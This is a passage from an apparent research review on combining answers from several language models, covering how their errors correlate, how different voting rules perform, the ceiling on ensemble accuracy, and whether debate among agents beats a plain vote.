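The same pattern appears with newer models and in a specialised field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, from October 2026, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 90.5%. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so it was a reasonable choice for anyone who didn't know which model to trust. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often missed it because the models that were wrong tended to choose the same option.

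The study also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer. Strong models clustered together regardless of maker. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is weak evidence about shared errors, because accurate models would often give the same correct answers even if their errors were unrelated.

Multiple-choice questions allow only a few wrong answers, so questions with numerical answers are a useful addition. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models gave rough estimates of unknown quantities. The error correlation was 0.91 between two estimates from the same model and 0.59 between two from different models. By the effective-votes formula, 30 estimates from one model are worth 1.10 independent ones, and 30 from different models are worth 1.65. Mixing models helped, but most of the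 shared error remained in the larger group's average.

Forecasting errors look even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes/no questions about events whose outcomes were known. It found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors, defined as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Part of that correlation is automatic, because the same outcome is subtracted from each model's forecast. Three forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. Some forecasts were also so close to 0 or 1 that the models may have seen the outcomes in training.

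### Does a different family of model help?

A common precaution is to have a model from one company check a model from another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested what this achieves. They define false agreement as the case in which two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation $\rho$, the rate of false agreement is

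$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Suppose two models each accept 25% of all false claims and $\rho$ is 0.36. They then make the same mistake on 13.0% of the false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 11.1%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but cutting both error rates to 20% reduces it to 9.8%.

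The experiment covered 15 open models from five families, with between 1.7 and 405 billion parameters. For most of the comparisons, Gorbett and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a true-or-false verdict from a model's internal activations, instead of using the models' written answers. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, while false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a designer would learn more from testing a particular pair than from checking who made the models.

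Using probes to read verdicts from the models' activations, instead of relying on their written verdicts, reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, once the researchers had matched how often the two methods gave the verdict "true". The improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers, which suggests that the models' shared errors don't come only from how they phrase or report a verdict.

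### Mistakes that one model repeats

A single model's samples can also agree on a wrong answer. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if a model gives the same wrong answer at temperature 0 and in 15 further samples at temperature 0.5. They counted such errors on science and trivia questions for nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Repeated sampling therefore misses a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

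Tan and colleagues confirmed this with a method that flags an answer as doubtful when a model's samples differ in meaning. It worked well on errors that varied between samples, but on self-consistent errors, which the model repeats across samples, it did about as well as guessing, or worse.

Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 42% and 60% that Kim and colleagues found. Kim and colleagues look only at questions that both models got wrong, while the 9.6% is a share of all Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that the larger Llama model answered correctly. Tan and colleagues also used questions without fixed options, which allowed a wider range of wrong answers, and they required the second model to repeat the error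 consistently. Their result shows that a second model can expose many of the first one's self-consistent errors, but not that the errors of several strong models are independent.

### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Different models also give similar responses to requests that have no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses per request from each model. They measured similarity by comparing the responses' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Between responses from the same model, the average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases.

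Responses to unrelated requests had similarity scores of only 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues note that this isn't a matched baseline, since any two metaphors about time share a topic and a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) built a stricter baseline from pairs of responses to the same request that express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. In a new test with 15 models, 80.5% of the responses about time compared it to a river, but nobody collected human responses to the same requests, and people may often make that comparison too.

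Similarity in meaning between models' open-ended responses is a poor guide to shared mistakes. Tieman and Markou compared 38 models on open-ended requests and then on ten question sets with known answers. Among equally capable pairs, those whose open-ended responses differed more in meaning shared about as many wrong answers as the rest. A measure of how the text is put together predicted shared mistakes better. It uses how well a compression program can shorten two models' responses when it processes them together, corrected for length and the mix of characters. Groups of five models chosen for diversity on this measure gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. This gain is small, and choosing models whose responses differ in meaning would have achieved less.

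### Hard questions and shared blind spots

Two students who both fail the hardest question in an exam need not have the same misconception, and the same goes for models. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed answers from the two leaderboards with this in mind. They used a model from educational testing, in which the probability that model $j$ answers item $i$ correctly is

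$$\Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i).$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the item is, $a_i$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Subtracting what these factors predict removed most of the correlation between models, and some correlations became slightly negative.

That result doesn't prove that the models err independently, because the analysis estimates how hard an item is from the models' answers. If an item fools every model, the analysis treats it as very hard, which leaves no shared error to explain. Jo and colleagues showed this by first analysing OpenAI's models alone. Those models' errors seemed almost unrelated, but a correlation among them appeared as the researchers added models from other companies. They also proved that, with enough hidden factors per item, any pattern of right and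 wrong answers can look independent.

A vote fails both when a question is hard and when the models share a blind spot, but the remedies differ. A hard question calls for a better model or more information, while a blind spot calls for an agent with different weaknesses, possibly a human. Telling the two apart requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the models, such as human agreement. The judges' errors overlapped strongly even on Kohli's 179 items with clear human agreement, so difficulty is unlikely to fully explain the overlap.

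### Where shared mistakes come from

Common ancestry is the easiest cause to check. Many open models are modified copies of a few base models. In Kim and colleagues' Hugging Face data, a shared base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, and a shared company raised it by 6.6. On HELM, a shared company added only 2.2 points. Also on HELM, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. Models from different companies may therefore share undisclosed ancestry.

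Shared ancestry can't explain most of the overlap in errors, though. In Kohli's study, errors had a correlation of about 0.44 for pairs of models from the same family and an average of 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families and had a correlation of 0.60. The study of rough estimates found no clear family effect.

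Shared training data is one plausible cause, because all the large developers train on text from the public web. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found that models from four families make the same kinds of errors about the world's writing systems, and argues that web text is the only thing the families have in common. But competing developers also use similar methods to turn a raw model into an assistant, and may train on text that other companies' models wrote. Jiang and colleagues mention such synthetic text as a possible cause, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* lists training on human ratings as another. None of these studies varied a language model's training data while keeping the later training fixed, or the reverse, so they don't show how much each contributes.

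Kohli's results show signs of a bias in the models themselves. The label "contradiction" was correct for only 16.5% of the MNLI items, but when all nine judges were wrong, 51% of their errors were choices of that label. The options were the same for every item, so a cleverly written wrong option can't explain this. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised their average error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46, which suggests that they also share ways of reasoning.

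Elsewhere, the questions themselves cause some of the shared mistakes. In the Colombian test, models tended to miss questions whose correct answer was "both" or "none of the above", choosing a specific, plausible option instead. Other questions that nearly all the models got wrong relied on a document missing from the prompt, or on a court ruling too recent for their training data. Tieman and Markou correct for tempting options by checking how often all the other models' wrong answers match on the same question. Like a difficulty score, their correction has the drawback of also removing any blind spot that all the models share.

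The format of a test can create false patterns too. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tend to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Kohli's result doesn't have this weakness, because reversing the order of the labels left the panel at 2.15 effective votes.

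Faulty answer keys are a particular problem for the finding that better models make more similar mistakes. Suppose that 2% of the keys in a four-option test are wrong, and that models otherwise err independently and pick wrong options at random. Two models that know the true answer 60% of the time would then give the same answer on about 35% of the questions where both are marked wrong, barely more than chance. For two models that know it 95% of the time, the figure would be about 87%, because most of the answers marked wrong for both would actually be right. The Colombian benchmark's expert reviewers missed at least one such mistake, in an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

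Errors in the answer keys therefore probably inflate the rise in agreement among the strongest models, but there is evidence that they don't cause all of the overlap. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiment, the models' written verdicts had an error correlation of 0.28 on a curated set of simple factual statements with almost no labelling mistakes, and 0.24 on the set with the most labelling mistakes.

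## Can a better voting rule make up for shared mistakes?

A majority vote counts every answer equally, so it fails whenever enough agents make the same mistake. Other rules also use how confident the agents are, what they expect the others to answer, or how reliable they have been in the past. Such a rule can select a correct minority answer, but only if the agents who gave it differ from the majority in more than their answer.

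### Five ways to count the same votes

Suppose five agents separately answer the question "Does Russia have more time zones than any other country?" The correct answer is no, because France has more. Each agent also states its confidence and predicts what share of the agents will say yes.

| Agent | Answer | Confidence | Predicted share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 60% | 90% |
| B | No | 95% | 70% |
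| C | Yes | 55% | 90% |
| D | Yes | 60% | 95% |
| E | No | 90% | 75% |

- A majority vote gives yes, by three votes to two.
- Confidence weighting adds up the confidence behind each answer. Yes gets 0.60 + 0.55 + 0.60 = 1.75 and no gets 0.95 + 0.90 = 1.85, so the group answers no.
- The "surprisingly popular" rule, which Dražen Prelec and colleagues published in 2017, picks the answer that gets more votes than the agents predicted. On average they expected 84% to say yes and 16% to say no. In fact 40% said no, so no wins.
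- A minority veto rejects a claim if a set number of agents object to it. If two objections are enough, B and E block the claim about Russia.
- Abstention leaves out unsure agents. If agents vote only when they are at least 70% confident, A, C and D drop out and no wins by two votes to nothing.

Four of the five rules give the right answer here because B and E know it, are sure of it and expect the others to get it wrong. If A, C and D were 95% confident and B and E only 60%, confidence weighting and abstention would both give "yes". If every agent predicted an even split, "yes" would be the surprisingly popular answer. The veto would still give the right answer, but it would also reject any true claim that two agents doubted.

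### Where the weights come from

If a designer knows how accurate each agent is, there is a best way to weight the votes. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, give an agent with accuracy $x$ on questions with $K$ options the weight

$$w = \ln\frac{(K-1)\,x}{1-x}.$$

On yes/no questions, an agent that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The strong agent can therefore outvote five weak ones but not six. No other rule that uses the same information is more accurate if the agents' answers are independent given the correct answer. If all the agents are equally accurate, the weights are equal and the best rule is a plain majority vote.

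These weights correct for differences in skill, but they don't help when the strongest agents share a mistake. This fits with how little Kohli gained by reweighting the nine judges.

Measuring agents' accuracy requires questions with known answers. Without them, agreement among a model's samples can be a better guide than its stated confidence. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) found that when a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was asked how confident it was, it was slightly worse than a coin toss at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. They then drew 128 samples per question and divided them into 16 groups of eight. The more the samples in a group agreed, the more of its vote the group kept for its own answer, and the rest went to groups with similar reasoning. On 12,032 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, this raised accuracy from 40.7% with a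 majority vote to 42.2%. At least one group was right on 44.7% of the questions, so the method achieved over a third of the possible gain.

Abstention can also rely on an agent's record. In Karge's model, agents first answer practice questions, learn which ones they got right and estimate their accuracy. An agent that starts with no idea of its accuracy and gets three out of five right concludes that it is better than chance with a probability of about 66%. It then votes if the required probability is 50% and abstains if it is 75%. Karge's proof assumes that the agents judge independently, and the evidence for the method so far comes only from simulations. The rule removes weak agents, but an agent can't tell from its record whether the current question is misleading. An agent that got 90% of the practice questions right will vote on the time zone question even if it hasn't thought of the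 French territories.

### A test of five rules

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether voting makes answers more truthful when no program can check them. They used five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters, from the Gemma, GPT-oss and Qwen families. The models answered 100 factual questions, 100 commonsense questions, 100 questions forecasting events after their training data ended, and 35 expert-level questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. Every question had two possible answers.

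For each question and prompt type, the researchers drew 25 samples from every model at temperature 0.7 and another 25 at 1.0. Some prompts asked for an answer, some for an answer with a confidence rating, and others for a prediction of how other language models would answer. They then compared majority voting, choosing the single most confident answer, confidence weighting, weighting by predicted popularity, and the surprisingly popular rule.

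No rule reliably beat a single sample. The results for the largest model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature 1.0 show no consistent winner:

| Questions | One sample, on average | Majority | Confidence weighting | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 69.9% | 69.9% | 71.2% | 72.1% |
| Commonsense | 75.6% | 77.1% | 72.2% | 75.3% |
| Forecasts | 51.8% | 52.1% | 53.8% | 52.0% |
| Expert | 21.4% | 20.2% | 14.6% | 25.4% |

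Pooling all five models' votes, 125 per question, didn't produce a consistent winner either. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed a model's most frequent answer in only 2.9% of cases, so the extra randomness added little variety.

The test is too small to rule out modest gains. With 100 questions, the margin of error on each voting result is up to about 10 percentage points. The forecasts are also a weak test of voting, because the individual models were right only about half the time, and Condorcet's theorem guarantees a benefit from majority voting only when voters do better than chance.

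One result looks like an error. On the commonsense questions, GPT-oss-20B's single samples were right 62.5% of the time, but its majority vote was right only 38.9% of the time. That could happen only if many of the wrong majorities were narrow, and narrow majorities should often change when the samples are redrawn. But the most frequent answer changed between temperatures in only 1.5% of cases here. The program may have misread some of the answers.

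The study was later presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, as *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*. Its summary for general readers suggests treating agreement as a possible warning that a question needs checking, not as proof that the answer is correct.

### Why the surprisingly popular rule failed

The surprisingly popular rule needs a minority of agents who know the answer and also know that most others will get it wrong. In the time-zone example, B and E lower the predicted share of "yes", but their votes lower the actual share even more. If no agent knows the answer, a gap between predictions and votes reflects only how well the agents predict one another's votes. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models were much better at predicting what other models would answer than at judging whether an answer was correct.

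On the expert questions, choosing the *opposite* of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. This isn't evidence that the models had the right answers, because majority votes of the individual models were right on only 9–29% of these questions, and simply reversing those votes would have been right 71–91% of the time. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam had rejected questions that leading models answered correctly, which left many questions where the obvious answer is wrong. On the factual questions, the ordinary rule was right 60–82% of the time, depending on the model, so reversing it would have made the results much less accurate. A designer would need to know in advance which kind of question the group is facing.

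Ai and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect little from the rule. In their version, a program predicts each agent's answer from how often the models agree across many questions. If the agents are better than chance, these predictions lean towards the correct answer, so the correct answer is less surprising. On average, it therefore leads by less under this rule than under a majority vote. With two options and equally accurate agents, both rules always pick the same winner. Ai and colleagues also designed an inverse version of the rule, which beat majority voting in their experiments.

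### Agreement where there is no right answer

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tested whether models agree only because they have learned the same facts and misconceptions. They showed the models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told each model to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, so shared knowledge could not explain any agreement.

Some pairs of models still agreed more than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of up to 0.35. This measure of agreement accounts for how often each model picks each letter, so a shared tendency to pick "B" can't explain the result. Something in the strings must have moved the models towards the same choices, perhaps just a capital B among the random characters. The experiment shows that models can respond alike without shared knowledge of the subject, but it doesn't show how much this contributes to their mistakes on real questions.

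### The limit on any choice among the answers

A voting rule can't pick a correct answer that no member gave, however it weighs the votes. Josef Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* uses this to limit how accurate a rule can be. Let $\beta$ be the all-wrong rate, meaning how often every member is wrong at once. A rule that always returns one of the members' answers must be wrong in those cases, so its accuracy is at most $1-\beta$. It can therefore beat the best single member's accuracy by at most that member's error rate minus $\beta$.

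The average correlation between pairs of agents cannot reveal $\beta$. Imagine two groups of three agents that answer four equally common types of question:

| Type of question | Who is wrong in group 1 | Who is wrong in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both groups, every agent is wrong half the time and every pair is wrong together a quarter of the time, so all the error correlations are zero. Yet the all-wrong rate is 0% in group 1 and 25% in group 2. The limit also doesn't predict how well a vote will do. Group 1's limit is 100%, but its majority is right only 25% of the time, while group 2's majority reaches its limit of 75%.

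Chen measured the all-wrong rate for 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1% because the estimate rests on so few problems. A standard common-factor model like the one Li and Hai use predicts only 2.1%. The observed rate is about 2.5 times as high, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4. Fitting a separate correlation for every pair of models raises the prediction only to 2.3%. The prediction is accurate for two models but falls further short as the group grows.

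The format of the question matters too. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. At least one model got each question right when options were given, but all the models missed the same 10 questions without them (12.7%, with an interval of 6.2% to 22.0%). Part of the difference is probably luck, since when dozens of models choose from a short list, at least one is likely to guess correctly. Such a guess raises the theoretical limit, but a voting rule has no basis for selecting it.

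An agent with different weaknesses can lower the all-wrong rate. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) looked at documents that the five best chatbot-style models all misclassified. A different type of model, trained for the task, correctly classified over half of these documents in one category, but only one of 44 in another. Chen's limit doesn't apply to a group that can produce a new answer, for example by looking up evidence or discussing the question.

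### Do the wrong answers scatter or coincide?

Voting works much better when agents make different mistakes, because the right answer can then win even if each agent is right less than half the time. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) also makes this point.

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) found large gains from voting on mathematics, where a wrong answer can be almost any number. Four models, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, each attempted every problem once without seeing the others' work. In one test, Qwen3-235B also wrote 12 candidate solutions per problem, and the panel's answers were used to select one. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, this method selected a correct solution 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for choosing the most frequent answer among the 12. The remaining problems had no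 correct candidate, so no selection method could have done better. On 674 olympiad problems, the panel raised accuracy from 65.4% to 72.6%.

All four models agreed on 85% of the problems in the MATH-500 benchmark, and when they agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time. Their wrong answers differed most clearly on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The panel's vote was wrong on 26 of these, but the four models never all gave the same wrong answer. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with up to ten options per question, they all chose the same wrong option on 14.3% of the questions.

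Liu's model of the panel separates how often the agents fail from whether their wrong answers match. Let $p$ be the agents' average accuracy, $r$ their error correlation and $s$ the probability that a wrong agent gives the most tempting wrong answer. The probability that all $n$ agents give that answer is

$$s^n \prod_{j=0}^{n-1}\frac{(1-p)c+j}{c+j}, \qquad c = \frac{1}{r}-1.$$

The product is the rate at which all the agents are wrong, which is 5.0% for four agents with an accuracy of 80% and an error correlation of 0.4. If $s$ is 0.9, all four give the same wrong answer 3.3% of the time, and a unanimous answer is right about 95% of the time. If $s$ is 0.3, they give the same wrong answer only 0.04% of the time, and a unanimous answer is right more than 99.9% of the time. A fuller version of the formula, which allows for several tempting answers, predicted the panel's accuracy on seven benchmarks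 to within 2.8 percentage points on average.

This helps to reconcile Liu's results with those of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues. Yes/no questions, which the latter describe as the most favourable setting for voting, are in one respect the least favourable, because everyone who is wrong must give the same answer. In their data, the most frequent answer to a problem from the MATH benchmark was right 74–96% of the time, depending on the model, without a program to check it, although they attribute the success of voting in mathematics to such programs. Trading decisions resemble yes/no questions. In one test in *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three models' calls on stocks had an error correlation of 0.96. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single model. The expected figure for independent votes was 64.9%.

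Wrong answers can cluster even in mathematics. When the most frequent answer among 200 samples from one model was wrong on a MATH problem, 65–87% of the wrong samples gave that same answer. Using several models helps, though part of the gain Liu found may come from adding stronger models. When Liu compared panels of different models with repeated samples at the same average accuracy, the gain was 12 to 17 points on the 2024 AIME problems but close to zero on the 2025 ones. Chen found that voting among three models of unequal strength usually did worse than the best of the three. Among models of similar strength, three different ones beat three samples of the best model by an average of 2.7 points.

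The results for science questions were less clear. Liu's panel was unanimous on about 26 of 198 graduate-level questions and, by the answer key, wrong on six of them. In two of the six, the marking program had rejected a correct answer because of its wording, so the panel was right on about 22 of the 26. The other four errors came from shared habits, such as giving an energy per mole when the key gave it per gram. Liu concludes that models share more misconceptions in science than in mathematics. But the panel answered only 37% of the science questions correctly, and low accuracy makes unanimous answers less reliable even if the models share no particular misconceptions.

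### Combining numerical estimates

When the answer is a quantity, the average of a group's guesses can be more accurate than any member's guess. If a person weighs 100 kg and two agents guess 80 kg and 120 kg, their average is exactly right. This works only when some guesses are too high and others too low. If both agents guess 20 kg too low, the average is also 20 kg too low.

Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the Machines*, tested this with three models from June 2025: GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2 11B. The models estimated the weights of people and small objects and the prices of products from photographs, with 100 items of each kind. The median of the three models' estimates at temperature 0 was closer to the truth than 68% of individual estimates. In one example, Qwen and GPT-4o-mini guessed a person's weight too low and Llama guessed it too high, so the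 median was closer than any one model's typical guess. The median also beat the mean, which a single wild guess can distort.

Sampling the same model at higher temperatures brought no significant improvement. Extra information helped more in one case, where adding the product's title cut the average error of the median price estimate from 88% to 45%. Individual models sometimes beat the group on a task, but none was best on every task.

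Talebirad and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, in which the combined forecasts of 12 models on 31 yes/no questions were about as accurate as those of 925 people. This result is more encouraging than the near-chance forecasts in Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' test, but 31 questions are too few to settle the matter.

### Mistakes that lean in a known direction

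A voting rule can partly correct a shared bias if the designer knows the direction of the bias. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote feedback on 366 faulty student programs and then judged one another's feedback. Most approved more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones.

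Because the judges erred towards approval, even a few objections were informative. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid comments. A veto rule, which rejected any comment that at least four of the 14 judges objected to, caught 30.9% and still approved 95.5% of the valid ones. The researchers used these votes to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. For the six models whose feedback humans had also marked, the largest error was 14.8 percentage points with a majority vote and 2.8 with the veto. Much of that difference came from missing or badly formatted verdicts. After the researchers repaired these, the majority vote's largest error fell to 4.8 points.

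The veto is better at estimating an overall error rate than at finding individual errors. About 75 in every 1,000 comments were invalid. At the reported rates, the veto would reject about 23 of these and about 42 valid comments. The total of 65 is close to 75, but nearly two-thirds of the rejected comments would be valid. Finding that four was the best threshold also required human labels. With the same kind of labels, Jain and colleagues could estimate each judge's bias directly, which reduced the largest error to 1.2 points.

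## Is a group more accurate if its members discuss before they vote?

Discussion before a vote usually doesn't make a group more accurate when every agent has the same information. In most experiments with a fair comparison, agents that discussed a question before voting did no better than agents that voted straight away or revised their answers alone, and they used several times as much computation. Most of these experiments used small open models. One stronger model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gained slightly from discussion.

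### What is a fair comparison?

A group that debates has several advantages over a single answer: more attempts at the question, a vote to combine them, a chance for members to revise, and access to one another's arguments. Only the last requires communication. To isolate the effect of the arguments, an experimenter needs to compare the debate with both a vote on the opening answers and a reflection control, in which the same number of agents revise alone and then vote.

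*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) found that copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B were slightly more accurate as a group when they revised their answers alone before voting than when they debated first. On a set of hard arithmetic word problems, ten copies that revised alone and then voted were right on 61.0%, compared with 58.8% for ten copies that debated and then voted. A single answer from the model was right on 25.6%.

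Many favourable reports do not compare discussion with a plain vote. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023), an early survey, notes that debate beat self-correction in the experiments of Du and colleagues, but those experiments compared a whole group with one agent rereading its own work. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two different models exchanged feedback once. They were more accurate than when they answered alone in 19 of 21 settings, by about 7% on average. Two agents that disagree cannot form a majority, so this design has no plain vote to compare with. Some of the models also gained more from reflecting on their own answers than from exchanging feedback.

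*Multi-LLM-Agents Debate* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared five debate methods with simpler single-agent strategies on nine benchmarks. The debate methods did not consistently outperform the simpler strategies, even when they used more computation.

### Five agents on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues compared debate directly with a vote on the opening answers. Groups of five identical agents answered questions on arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic and common sense, completed short texts, and judged which of two responses people would prefer. The researchers tried full, sparse and centralised communication, each in debates of two, three and five rounds. The averages over the seven benchmarks were:

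| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best of the nine debate variants | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The vote was more accurate even though the table compares it with the best debate variant for each model, which favours debate. It also used five responses per question, while a two-round debate uses 15. Longer debates did worse. When every Qwen agent saw every other agent's responses, average accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five. Groups with a central agent did worse on average than a single agent.

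Qwen's result depends heavily on one benchmark, a set of 100 sums. The vote got 99% of them right, and the debate variant in the table got 76%. Without the sums, Qwen's averages are nearly the same, at 73.2% for the vote and 73.4% for the debate. Llama's groups still did better with a plain vote when the sums are left out, by 69.7% to 67.4%.

Larger models gave similar results. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote and the best debate variant were within half a point on both benchmarks tested. Three GPT-4 agents did slightly better with a vote on arithmetic (99.7% against 98.7%) and slightly better with debate on commonsense questions (87.9% against 87.2%). Giving the Qwen2.5-7B agents different roles, such as doctor or psychologist, produced a small advantage for debate in medicine (84.2% against 82.4%), but the vote kept a clear lead in school mathematics.

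Earlier researchers, including Du and colleagues, may have found that debate beat voting partly because of the program that read the agents' answers. Choi and colleagues told their agents to end with the final answer in a fixed format. On the school mathematics problems, the vote then scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%. When they instead used Du and colleagues' method of picking out the answers, the vote scored 67.0% and debate 75.3%. The older method marked many correct responses as wrong, and a debate may give agents more chances to write an answer the program can read.

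### What happens if agents only count heads?

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model in which debate leaves each agent's expected accuracy unchanged. An agent holds a weight $\alpha_k$ for each possible answer $k$. Let answer 1 be correct and let $A$ be the sum of the weights. The agent's belief in the correct answer is

$$p = \frac{\alpha_1}{A},$$

and this is also the probability that it gives that answer. (In the full model, the agent first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these weights and then draws an answer. Averaging over the first draw gives $p$.)

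In each round the agent reads $n$ answers and adds 1 to the weight of an option for every answer that names it. If $c$ of the answers are correct, its new belief is $(\alpha_1 + c)/(A + n)$. Suppose that the agents it reads hold the same belief $p$ on average. The expected number of correct answers is then $np$, and since $\alpha_1 = pA$, the expected new belief is

$$\frac{\alpha_1 + np}{A + n} = \frac{pA + np}{A + n} = p.$$

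A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game.

An agent with weight 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one has a belief of 0.6 in the right answer. It reads the answers of four peers who are each right with probability 0.6. On average 2.4 of them are right, so the agent's expected new belief is $(3 + 2.4)/(5 + 4) = 0.6$. In any one debate, its belief can rise to as much as 0.78 if all four peers are right or fall to as little as 0.33 if all four are wrong, but the changes average to zero across debates.

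Voting raises accuracy. Five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68.3% of the time. If the same five agents read all five opening answers, update their weights and answer again, each is still right 60% of the time, but the majority is right only 66.7% of the time. They have all updated on the same five answers, so they tend to be wrong at the same time. In the extreme case, all five copy one randomly chosen agent, and the vote is right 60% of the time, no more often than a single agent.

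In the same calculation, if each agent is right only 40% of the time, a vote of five is right 31.7% of the time before the exchange and 33.3% after it. Accuracy rises because copying weakens the majority's advantage, and here the majority is usually wrong. The theorem therefore proves only that an agent which just counts answers doesn't become more accurate on average. It doesn't prove that debate can never beat a vote, although Zhu and colleagues describe it that way.

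The proof also assumes that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds for identical agents that all see one another, but it can fail after the first round if the agents are connected in a chain or a ring.

The model fits some results from real agents but not others. Choi and colleagues ran the next round of a debate on formal logic five times from the same starting point. In six such tests, the agents' average accuracy changed by at most 2.3 percentage points. In longer debates, accuracy also stayed mostly flat from the first round onwards, but those figures leave out the change between the opening answers and the first round. A single Qwen agent got 81.4% of the sums right, but after one round of debate the average agent got only 54.0% right. On school mathematics, the figure fell from 87.1% to 77.4%. A fair game doesn't produce losses of that size,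 so on these tasks reading one another's responses made the agents less accurate.

### When a good argument counts for more

The agents in this model give every answer the same weight, whatever reasons come with it. Real agents read full responses and can check a calculation or notice a missing fact. In the time-zone example, B persuaded A by listing French territories, even though B was outnumbered.

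Debate can help or harm, depending on which arguments the agents find more convincing. Suppose the example changes so that a correct answer adds 1.5 to an agent's weights, because its reasons hold up, and a wrong answer adds 1. After reading four peers, the agent with a belief of 0.6 has an expected belief of about 0.64. If the wrong answers add 1.5 instead, because they sound better, and the correct answers add 1, the expected belief falls to about 0.56.

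Choi and colleagues measured how much debate could improve by freezing each agent's answer once it was correct. Qwen's average accuracy rose as high as 83.6%, well above the plain vote's 76.9%. This method requires the answer key. When the researchers instead had agents keep any answer that matched the majority's, debate improved to about 76%, roughly what a vote achieves without debate.

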